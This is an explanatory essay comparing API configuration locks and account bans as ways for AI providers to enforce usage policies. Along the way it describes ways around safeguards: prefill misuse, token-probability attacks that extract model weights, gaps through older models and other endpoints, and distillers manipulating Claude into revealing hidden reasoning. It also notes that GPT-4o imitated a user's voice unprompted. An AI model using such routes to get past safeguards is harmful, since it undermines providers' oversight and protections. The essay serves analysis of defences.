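# API Configuration Locks and Account Bans: Two Ways to Enforce the Rules on Using an AI Model

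## Two ways to stop a prohibited use

Providers are companies, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, that run large AI models on computers they control and let other people's software use those models over the internet. That software reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), a set of agreed formats for requests and answers. Providers make this access subject to a usage policy, which is a written list of prohibited uses. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) in force since 20 November 2026 prohibits weapons development, fraud, malicious hacking and training rival models on OpenAI's outputs, among many other uses.

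A provider has two main ways to enforce a usage policy. With a configuration lock, it builds the API so that a customer's software cannot request the prohibited use, because the setting does not exist, has one fixed value, or triggers an error when anyone tries to change it. With account termination, or a ban, it leaves the option open, watches for violations, and closes the accounts of the people it finds responsible.

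With a lock, the API checks each request against a rule, and the provider doesn't have to judge the customer. A biologist and a bioterrorist get the same error message. To ban an account, the provider has to notice the customer, work out what they are doing and decide that the policy forbids it, and by then the model has usually answered some requests. Most of the advantages and disadvantages of the two methods result from this difference.

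### The path of a request

Take an invented example, a small firm that sells a homework app built on a provider's model. The firm holds the account and pays the bills, so the firm is the customer. A pupil who types a question into the app is an end user. The provider has a contract with the firm and may not know that the pupil exists. (Providers' own writing does not always keep the two apart. In OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), a footnote concedes that the "user" of the API may be either one, depending on context.)

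The pupil's question travels like this:

1. The app passes the question to the firm's own server. The server adds the firm's instructions, its settings (which model to use, how long the answer may be) and an API key, a secret string that works like a password for software. In its *Authentication* guide, Anthropic tells customers to keep the key on their server, since anyone who uses a webpage can read a key written into its code.
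2. The provider checks the key, which ties the request to an account. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, responses carry an identifier for the organisation that the key belongs to. If the provider has closed the account, the request ends here.
3. The API checks the request against its technical rules. Locks act at this point, before the model has produced a word. Anthropic's API, for instance, rejects any request to the model larger than 128 megabytes. Nothing in the documentation connects that limit with misuse, but a lock against misuse has the same mechanics: the request breaks a rule and an error comes back.
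4. The model writes its answer, often sending it piece by piece as it goes.
5. The answer returns to the firm's server, and from there to the pupil.

A third method, the per-request classifier, works around step four. It is a program that reads a request, or the answer as it appears, and judges whether the content is harmful. At Anthropic, a classifier can cut off an answer partway. In the sample in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the answer stops after "Hello.." and comes with a label explaining that the request could enable cyber harm. The guide distinguishes this from the error returned when a request fails a validation check, and from the model's own refusals, which arrive as ordinary text. Because a classifier judges meaning, it can misinterpret content, unlike a size limit. It also judges one request at a time, so a customer whose request it blocks still has an account and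 can send another.

Bans follow repeated suspect requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, part of its developer documentation, describes one such process. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk. If a customer's organisation repeatedly reaches the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

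This is alarming for the homework firm, because one pupil's misuse could end everyone's access to the app. OpenAI therefore lets customers attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to that user's requests, so that it can block one person without blocking the firm. This system depends heavily on the customer, because OpenAI recommends sending the codes but doesn't require it, and asks customers to prevent blocked people from opening new accounts in the app. OpenAI also warns that it cannot currently unblock an identifier.

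Classifiers and bans are often parts of one system, in which the classifier detects incidents and enough incidents lead to a ban. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses both. The developer's classifiers reject harmful requests immediately and log them. An account that keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the person to the authorities. Other bans start instead with weeks of work by human investigators or a tip from another company.

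### From reviewing applications to watching accounts

Providers did not begin with this division of labour. OpenAI's history is the best documented, though nearly all of the documentation is OpenAI's own.

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 as a private beta for GPT-3, then its language model. On its launch page, it gave misuse as one of three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the model, because nobody can adjust access to a model that is already on other people's computers. It promised to terminate access for harassment, spam and similar misuse, but its main protection was a "production review" that every application had to pass before going live. OpenAI asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who its end users were and how the customer planned to address misuse. A later version of the review form required the maximum length of inputs and outputs, a description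 of safeguards such as rate limits and content filters, and a short video of the application running, including its response to an irrelevant or inappropriate input. Customers could typically expect a reply within two business days.

In this kind of review, which is neither a lock nor a ban, a person judged the customer's plan before the application was in use. Approval was weak evidence of what the application would do a year later.

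OpenAI was using something close to a lock in the same period. It expected people to misuse GPT-3 to generate long misleading articles, like those that earlier influence operations had written by hand, so it set a maximum length for generated text. Then it ran a pilot study of longer outputs. OpenAI reported in a 2022 post that the restrictions had "little effect on policy violations", and that it had come to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk. OpenAI's post gives no numbers, so it is hard to know how reliable the finding is. It is still a useful early case, because the limit apparently failed by targeting the wrong kind of output, rather than because people got around it.

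Monitoring turned up abuses that OpenAI had not ranked highly in advance. In the same post, OpenAI mentions spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. These examples support monitoring, since a provider can only lock what it has thought of. OpenAI also says that it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3, but it does not say how many tried, so readers can't tell what share it caught.

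The review then went in stages:

- On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for the API but went on reviewing applications before they went live.
- On 25 October 2022, by the changelog of its usage policies, it let developers launch without waiting for approval, as long as they had submitted the application and complied with the policies.
- On 9 November 2022 it stopped requiring customers to register applications at all. It would look for violations by "a combination of automated and manual methods" instead.

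The wider announcement came the following spring in OpenAI's post *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, which SiliconANGLE (2023) covered on 1 March 2023. OpenAI listed the end of pre-launch review among several improvements for developers and said that better automated monitoring had made it possible, but did not say how good the monitoring was. The list also included a default 30-day retention period for API customers' data. A provider needs some record of past use to look for patterns.

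Public reporting started about a year later. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), published on 14 February, announced that the company had closed accounts belonging to five groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used its models to translate, look things up, fix code and draft material for phishing (deceptive messages meant to get people to hand over passwords or open harmful files). Microsoft's threat intelligence team, which had worked with OpenAI on the operation, published technical details the same day. This provides some corroboration, but not from an independent source. OpenAI also admitted that it would "not be able to stop every instance" of such misuse.

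This was the first threat report, the field's term for a public account of malicious operations that a provider has found on its service and disrupted. OpenAI published a second, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, on 30 May 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, October 2025) puts OpenAI's total since February 2024 at more than 40 networks disrupted and reported. Anthropic also has a team for this work. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, the company commits to regular reports and says it disrupts operations by banning the accounts involved.

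OpenAI has recently brought back advance approval for some uses. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that, since 20 November 2026, a business has needed OpenAI's approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. National security and law enforcement uses also need prior approval. The homework firm would be exempt because it only builds the model into its own product. A business that passes on direct access is harder to police from outside because many people unknown to OpenAI may use the model through a single account.

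### What a provider can show

Stopping misuse is one task and convincing somebody else that the misuse has stopped is another. Engineers have a format for the second, the assurance case. Under *assurance case* in its glossary, the US standards agency NIST gives a definition from an international standard, which comes down to a document that supports a stated claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. Here is a made-up one in three lines:

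- **Claim:** No customer can get an answer longer than 1,000 words from this model in a single request.
- **Argument:** Customers can reach the model only through the API, and the API rejects every request for a longer answer before the model receives it.
- **Evidence:** The code that performs the check, and a test in which 10,000 requests for longer answers all came back as errors.

The argument has at least two problems. First, it gives no evidence for the word "only". Anthropic's models, for example, are also available through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and in some of those arrangements the partner operates the platform, not Anthropic. A real case would have to cover every such route. Second, the claim may not be the one people care about. If the worry is long misleading articles, a customer can ask for several short pieces and do the same harm without making the claim false.

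When the property is safety, the document is called a safety case. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a safety case must be about outcomes, so "we tested the system with the best methods" is not enough, and that the reader starts by presuming the system is unsafe. It also records the complaint that safety cases can give false assurance, and notes that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work, although most practitioners think they do.

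The argument that a weak model is safe can be short, because a model that is unable to help with a serious harm needs no safeguards against it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025), once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs explicit mitigations and the safety argument has to rest on them. Locks, classifiers and bans then become part of that argument.

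A safety case holds only within a stated scope, and for AI systems Buhl and colleagues count who can access the model, and in what ways, among the key elements of that scope. The same model may power a homework app that accepts only algebra questions and a tool that writes anything for anyone. In 2020, OpenAI was already treating open-ended applications as "especially susceptible to misuse". In April 2026 it released its GPT-5.5 model in its own products first, and in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* it promised the API version "very soon". Although the model was the same, on 24 April OpenAI updated the *GPT‑5.5 System Card*, its published account of the model's safety, to add information about safeguards for use through the API.

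Customers' choices can also change what the provider can see. With *GPT‑6 Astra*, released in September 2026, OpenAI offers eligible API customers zero data retention, which means it does not store their requests and responses. A lock works equally well for those customers, but a search for suspicious patterns has less data to examine. Anyone making an assurance case that relies on monitoring would have to explain how it covers those customers.

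It therefore matters which prohibited uses each method can stop and what each allows a provider to prove to someone who will not take the provider's word for it.

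## How a configuration lock works

Anthropic's Claude models provide useful examples of configuration locks because Anthropic documents its refusals, including the wording of the error messages. But this means most of the facts come from the company that built the locks.

### The check, step by step

The homework firm's request to the provider combines content, such as the pupil's question, with settings, which are named fields with values. One of the settings can be a list of tools. (A tool is a function that the model can ask to use, for instance to look up a page of a textbook.) The API then goes through four steps:

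1. It identifies the account from the API key. Some rules apply to the account and not to anything in the request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, customers who want to use Fable 5.2 normally have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. If an organisation has no such arrangement, every request it sends to that model fails.
2. It looks up the rules for the model that the request names. A setting that works on one model can cause an error on its successor.
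3. It compares the settings with those rules. The comparisons are simple, such as whether a field is present or whether its value is on a list.
4. It serves the request as it stands, alters it and serves the result, or refuses it with an error.

A refusal at step four carries the status code 400, the web's code for a faulty request. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that when a safety classifier declines a request, the response instead carries the code 200, for success, and a label that names the policy area.

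Altered requests are easier to miss. On several recent Claude models, if a request includes a record of the model's earlier reasoning that was produced under an unconnected account, the API removes the record and processes the rest. The customer gets a normal answer, perhaps more slowly, and learns of the removal only if its software has requested a list of such changes.

Because the check involves no judgement, the provider can publish the rule without weakening it. Anthropic, for example, added a field to its API in October 2026 that reports whether each model lets customers switch its reasoning off, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. A provider that published exactly how it spots suspicious accounts would help people avoid detection. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a founding paper of computer security, the MIT computer scientists Jerome Saltzer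 and Michael Schroeder recommended "open design", the principle that a protection mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works.

Customers can set some locks themselves. An administrator can now turn off Claude's web-fetching tool for a whole organisation, and any ordinary API request that includes the tool then gets a 400 error. Organisations can also list the internet addresses they send requests from, and Anthropic refuses requests to the covered services from any other address. This limits the damage if someone steals an API key. These locks work the same way as the provider's own, but the customer uses them to protect itself from intruders and its own staff.

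### Three kinds of lock

The bluntest kind of lock leaves a feature out of the API or rejects every request that uses it. Recent Claude models have three examples.

One is prefill, where the customer writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Anthropic used to teach customers to do this. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains that an opening curly bracket makes Claude skip its introduction and produce JSON, a standard data format that other programs can read, and that a character's name in square brackets helps Claude stay in role during a long story. With Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic stopped accepting prefills, and Fable 5.2 does not accept them either.

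Anthropic appears to have removed prefill for safety reasons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes prefill as "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models", though it doesn't explicitly give this as the reason for the removal. The card also says that a related route, through the earlier turns of a conversation, is still open, and that Opus 4.6 remains vulnerable to it, though less so than other models.

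The lock also changed how Anthropic scored its safety tests. For Opus 4.6, it ran about 2,400 automated investigations in which another AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour. The testing model could still use prefill, since this sometimes drew out useful information. But for many of the criteria, Anthropic told the scoring model to disregard anything Opus 4.6 did only in response to a prefill, reasoning that no real customer could cause it. That is reasonable as long as the lock applies everywhere, but if customers could use prefill some other way, the scores would understate the risk.

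Another example is the forced tool call. Normally the model decides whether to use a tool. Many earlier Claude models also let the customer require one, so the homework firm could make the model use a calculator for every arithmetic question. On Opus 5.5, trying this returns the message "tool_choice: type "tool" and "any" are not supported for this model". The firm can still leave the choice to the model or forbid tools altogether. Anthropic gives no safety reason for this lock, and there may not be one.

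The remaining example is switched-off reasoning. Recent Claude models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which takes time and costs money, so some customers used to turn this off. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 return an error if they try. Anthropic gives no safety reason here either, but there is some evidence of a benefit. In a follow-up to the Opus 4.6 investigations, switching off extended reasoning made that model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and so did setting its "effort" to low, which makes it reason less. Anthropic doesn't report the size of either effect. Low effort is still available on Fable 5.2, so if the lock is meant to prevent misuse, it covers only one of the two settings that increased compliance in that test.

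A milder kind of lock leaves the feature in place and fixes its value. Customers could traditionally adjust a model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Anthropic now tells customers of Fable 5.2 to leave out temperature and two similar settings, and some values cause an error. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, custom values for these settings on several older models can leave text without a reliable watermark, the hidden signal that identifies it as AI-written. This may be why Anthropic restricts the values on newer models, but that is a guess.

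(The border between these two kinds isn't sharp. Reasoning that a customer can't switch off is also a setting with its value fixed at "on".)

The other kind of lock restricts a record to the context that produced it. The main example is Claude's reasoning records, which on Fable 5.2 work only in the account and conversation they came from. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* presents this rule mainly as protection against people who copy the model's abilities. A related rule applies to the agents that Anthropic runs for customers on its own servers. Since October 2026, such an agent has been able to fetch a web address only if the address has already appeared in the session, for instance in a user's message or a search result. If the agent makes up an address, it gets an error. Anthropic says this reduces the risk of data exfiltration, the leaking of private information to outsiders. Rules of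 this kind are harder to build than a check for a forbidden value, because the API has to know what happened earlier.

### Token probabilities and preset voices

Two older locks have a clearer purpose than most of Anthropic's. The first protects the model itself.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) and then picking a token. Some APIs show customers the highest of these probabilities, which helps them judge how confident the model is, and some let customers make particular tokens more or less likely. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities showed that these features revealed more than the providers intended. Using only API requests, they recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less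 than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, would cost less than $2,000.

A final layer is a small part of a model and isn't enough to run a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the result proved that ordinary API access could expose exact internal details of a commercial model. The researchers told the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make the attack harder. As one defence, the paper suggests refusing any request that uses both settings at once, while keeping each available separately, because having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. The paper also describes slower methods that need less information, so such a restriction makes the attack more expensive but not impossible.

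Providers never adopted a common policy on returning token probabilities. In 2025, OpenAI's API still returned up to 20 probabilities per token for some models but rejected requests for them on its reasoning models. Anthropic's API had no setting for requesting them.

The second lock is meant to prevent impersonation. In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a system that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but decided against a general release, citing the risk of misuse. Customers of its speech API could choose only from a short list of preset voices, which they selected by name. The API had no field for a recording, so a fraudster with a recording of somebody's grandson could not use the API to copy his voice.

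OpenAI applied the same restriction to the voice mode of its GPT-4o model later that year, but found that it was not enough, because the model could produce voices that customers could not request. The GPT-4o system card reports that in rare cases during testing, the model began to imitate the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI therefore added a classifier that stops the output if the voice departs from the preset.

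OpenAI has since relaxed the lock for eligible customers, who can create custom voices if they supply a recording of the speaker giving consent. Other customers still choose from the list.

### Coverage and collateral

All of these examples fit one definition. A lock is a rule P that every request the provider serves satisfies. P is a yes-or-no test on the parts of a request that the API can read. The API can enforce P by refusing requests that fail the test, altering them until they pass, or offering no way to write a request that would fail.

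The definition doesn't mention harm, so a lock can work perfectly and prevent nothing. Two further numbers describe how useful it is:

- coverage = harmful requests refused ÷ all harmful requests
- collateral = legitimate requests refused ÷ all legitimate requests

(An altered request counts as refused if the alteration takes away what the sender wanted.)

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. It locks a setting that appears in 80 of the harmful requests and 495 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. On the first day, the coverage is 80% and the collateral is 5%. The trade is less attractive in absolute numbers, because the lock blocks about six legitimate requests for every harmful one.

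People then adapt to the lock. Suppose 60 of the 80 harmful requests never needed the setting, so their senders rewrite them and get what they wanted. Most of the legitimate customers also find a way to work without the setting.

| | Harmful requests (100) | Legitimate requests (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused on the first day | 80 (80%) | 495 (5%) |
| Still impossible after everyone adapts | 20 (20%) | 45 (about 0.5%) |

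The second row matters more because it shows that a lock prevents a harm only if the harm needs the setting. OpenAI's early limit on the length of GPT-3's output apparently failed because the harms it was meant to prevent didn't need long outputs. The restriction on token probabilities worked better because the cheapest attack relied on them.

For legitimate customers, the second row depends on what substitute the provider offers. Someone who used prefill to get clean JSON can switch to structured outputs, a feature that makes the answer follow a format the customer specifies. But Anthropic doesn't offer structured outputs on Fable 5.2 to organisations that manage their own encryption keys. These organisations have to ask for the format in their instructions and check the result in their own code. They are a small group, but the lock makes this extra work permanent for them.

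A lock also works only on settings the software can read, so it can't enforce most of a usage policy. For example, a bank and a fraudster might each request a polite 100-word email asking a customer to confirm some account details. Both requests name the same model and maximum length, and neither uses any tools. A rule based on settings can refuse both or neither, because the requests differ only in the sender's purpose, which is not a setting. Adding a field for customers to declare their purpose would not separate them, because the fraudster would give the same answer as the bank.

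If harmful and legitimate requests use the same mix of settings, any rule based on settings refuses the same share of each. Coverage then equals collateral, so a provider that blocks half of the harmful requests also blocks half of the legitimate ones. A lock can do better only to the extent that the two mixes differ. The largest gap between coverage and collateral that any such rule can achieve is the total variation distance between the mixes, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

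Custom voices are a borderline case. An API can detect whether a request includes a recording, but not whether the speaker agreed to it. OpenAI's consent requirement lets software or staff partly check for that agreement. This is a clever solution, but it is only as reliable as the check that the person consenting is the person in the sample.

Providers can't measure coverage directly, because a refused request produces no answer to inspect and nobody knows how many harmful requests there were. Collateral is easier to estimate if, before locking the setting, the provider counts the customers who use it and asks some of them why. For example, Anthropic's rule on reasoning records can prevent customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that customers have legitimate reasons to make such edits, and it introduced alternatives for the most common ones.

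### Every route to the model

By definition, a lock must check every request, but in practice many locks miss some. Saltzer and Schroeder called this requirement complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an AI model, this means that the lock must check every request, whatever route it takes to the model.

A lock that covers nearly all ordinary traffic can still miss most of the harmful requests. Suppose that 98% of ordinary traffic passes through locked routes and 2% through one that the provider forgot. Most customers have no reason to look for the forgotten route, but people who want the locked feature do, and they may tell each other where it is.

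Saltzer and Schroeder also concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that engineers should be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. A provider that vets a customer once, grants an exemption and never checks again is taking such a shortcut.

Forgotten or deliberate, the gaps tend to be in the same few places.

An endpoint is an address in the API that does one job, such as answering questions or counting the tokens in a request. Each endpoint may have its own code for checking settings. Anthropic also applies its ban on forced tool calls at the token-counting endpoint, although that endpoint never produces an answer. Other providers have been less consistent. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) reports that a feature removed at one endpoint stayed available at another.

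**An older model.** Providers usually introduce a lock with a new model and leave older ones unchanged to avoid breaking their customers' software. Claude Opus 5 still accepts forced tool calls, and it lets customers switch off reasoning at all but the highest effort levels. The risk this creates depends on the harm, since an older model with more settings doesn't help someone whose task needs the newest model's abilities. But Anthropic describes the older models as significantly open to misuse through prefill. These gaps close only when the provider retires the model, as Anthropic planned to do with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026.

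Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, but not every recent Claude model does. Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, rejects the setting that turns reasoning off completely but accepts another that turns off the reasoning before the answer begins.

A provider can exempt some accounts from a lock. On four Claude models, the rule that ties reasoning records to their conversation is compulsory only for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have no such exemption. Other exemptions depend on vetting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms, with looser biology safeguards for vetted users of Mythos and similar arrangements planned for cybersecurity. Those safeguards aren't API settings, but exemptions from a lock limit a provider's claims in the same way. The provider can no longer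 say that nobody can do something, only that nobody outside the programme can. That claim depends on how well the provider vets people and whether anyone else gets hold of their keys.

Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 through six platforms, several of them belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the locks are not the same on all six. For example, an older version of the tool that lets Claude operate a computer still works on Amazon Bedrock but causes an error on the other platforms. Anthropic gives no safety reason for that restriction, so the exception may be harmless.

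The prefill lock seems to have stayed in place after at least one such move. Databricks, a data company, offers Claude models through its own API. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a developer, cormierjohn, asked other users for help after that API rejected a prefilled request to Opus 4.7 with the words "This model does not support assistant message prefill." This is one forum post about one model, but it comes from a frustrated customer who had no reason to make the lock look good.

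A model on six platforms, with three endpoints on each and two classes of account, has 36 routes to check, and each older model the provider still serves has its own set. The checks are easy to automate because the correct response to a forbidden setting is known in advance on every route.

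## Hidden reasoning and model copying: one harm, both methods

Anthropic locks Claude's reasoning records to stop other AI companies from copying the model's abilities, and many of its bans have the same purpose. This makes copying a good case for comparing locks with bans, although nearly all the figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

### Learning from another model's answers

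Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model, the student, to answer in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a widely used and legitimate method. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost customers less.

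Providers object when a competitor does this secretly and without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from 10 September, uses the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to extract a model's capabilities and reproduce them in another model. The training may be identical to that used in permitted distillation, but illicit distillation lacks permission and usually involves fraud, such as fake accounts and stolen credit cards.

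The reasoning a model writes before its answer is the most valuable thing to copy, because a student model learns more from it, as a pupil learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes a test by Anthropic in which a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Training on summaries of the reasoning instead gave a score of 71.8%.

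OpenAI reported a similar experiment in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trained some copies of one student model on exact reasoning and others on summaries and final answers. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese technology report, the copies trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI present distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. A student can pick up the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, so it may help with a cyberattack when the teacher would refuse. Anthropic says that in its research, distillation helped students gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. If that is right, a provider can't solve the problem by protecting only its model's answers on dangerous topics.

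Critics have questioned how large the threat is and whether those complaining are in a position to do so. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions. Fortune (2026) notes alongside Anthropic's accusations that the company paid $1.5 billion in September 2025 to settle claims that it had downloaded books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement is a fair reason to question Anthropic's consistency, but it doesn't show whether the accusations are true.

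### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February, when it said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that a White House memo in April alleged that such campaigns were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection.

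In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter in which Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked with the company.

The September report brought the number of accused companies to seven, including all three from February. These are its figures for the four largest campaigns, with daily averages worked out from them:

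| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor measure of who was most active. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

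Anthropic calls the Alibaba campaign the largest distillation attack it has measured. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. The operators collected Claude's reasoning and, Anthropic says, used it to help train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned the first of their two main pools of accounts, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

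The June and September figures suggest that the campaign grew after Anthropic noticed it. If both were counted the same way, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, an average of around 2.2 million a day, compared with about 640,000 a day in the June letter. The account numbers are harder to reconcile, since the June letter lists almost 25,000 accounts.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers had no way of knowing this, and one of them, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, sent requests that exposed live passwords to a foreign provider.

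Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used Claude for a different stage of the work. It took reasoning it had already captured and ran it back through Claude to tidy it up for training. It rotated through 273 accounts to do this, and Anthropic counted 770,609 such exchanges in ten days.

Anthropic's totals therefore measure unauthorised use, of which copying is an unknown fraction. An "exchange" in its count may be a piece of reasoning that went into a training set, a forwarded customer request that nobody saved, or help with unrelated engineering.

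### Can anyone check the attribution?

Anthropic says it attributes these campaigns to the named companies with high confidence, but outsiders have little evidence with which to check this. Anthropic lists no web domains or internet addresses for the distillation campaigns, though it does for some other operations in the same report, such as a network of fake dating apps, and other investigators can look those up.

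The best outside support comes from the US government. Two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), in which they accused six companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and said that the Chinese government probably knew. Their list differs from Anthropic's, since it includes StepFun and leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime. But Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities where appropriate, so some of the agencies' evidence may have come from Anthropic.

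The advisory also contains an apparent mistake. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so either the list or the dates must be wrong. This doesn't refute the main accusation, but it's a reason not to treat the advisory as a careful independent audit.

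A second provider, OpenAI, saw the same kind of attack, which gives some support for the general pattern, although OpenAI also competes with the accused companies. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, notes that OpenAI made similar allegations about DeepSeek to a congressional committee. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, describes a campaign since early July to extract hidden reasoning from the company's own models.

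Alibaba, one of the accused companies, had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. The article quotes Tian Feng, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, one of the companies that Anthropic accused three months later. China's commerce ministry said that the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to 财新网's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

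A more interesting objection comes from 虎嗅网's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title translates roughly as "The founders of China's AI models are politically stupid". It accepts much of the story and scolds those founders for taking foolish risks. But it also argues that Anthropic has put three different things (breach of contract, account fraud, and the silent forwarding of customers' data) under one frightening name to persuade Congress to outlaw training on another model's outputs.

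The distinction matters for enforcement as well as politics. A ban can respond to all three, since each involves an account, but a lock on reasoning records addresses only the extraction of reasoning. It would not help Moonshot's customers, whose requests could still go to Claude and come back with ordinary answers.

### What the lock checks

Claude's API doesn't show customers the full reasoning. It returns a readable summary along with the full reasoning, encrypted so that only Anthropic's systems can read it. Anthropic calls this encrypted reasoning a thinking block. The customer's software sends the whole conversation back with each new request, including the block, because Claude works better when it can see its earlier reasoning.

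According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek got past an earlier version of this protection by manipulating Claude into writing out its hidden reasoning. OpenAI also says that the operators of the campaign against its own models did not break its encryption.

Anthropic responded with preserved thinking, introduced with Claude Fable 5.1. The API now checks that everything before a thinking block is unchanged since Claude produced the block. That covers the system prompt (the customer's standing instructions), the list of tools and every earlier message. Anthropic says changing this material is a common technique in distillation campaigns.

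The homework firm's system prompt tells Claude to give hints before answers, and the only tool is a calculator. When a pupil asks why 91 isn't a prime number, Claude sends back a hint and a thinking block.

The pupil then asks about 97. The firm's server sends the same system prompt and tool, the first question, the hint and its thinking block, and then the new question. Nothing before the thinking block has changed, so the API accepts the request and Claude can read its earlier reasoning when it answers.

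Suppose instead that the firm wants shorter answers, so its server adds "Use no more than 50 words" to the system prompt and changes nothing else. Because the text before the block is now different, the API refuses the request and returns a 400 error with the message that the block "is bound to a different conversation".

The firm has done nothing wrong, but the lock can't distinguish it from Zhipu. The firm can fix the problem by putting the new instruction at the end of the conversation, because the rule allows additions. It can also ask the API to drop any thinking blocks that fail the check. The request then succeeds, and Claude answers without seeing its old reasoning.

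The option to drop blocks is sensible. It keeps an honest customer's app running without helping a copier, since Claude can't reveal reasoning it never received. But Claude may have to work things out again, which costs the customer more. Anthropic recommends dropping blocks only as a stopgap.

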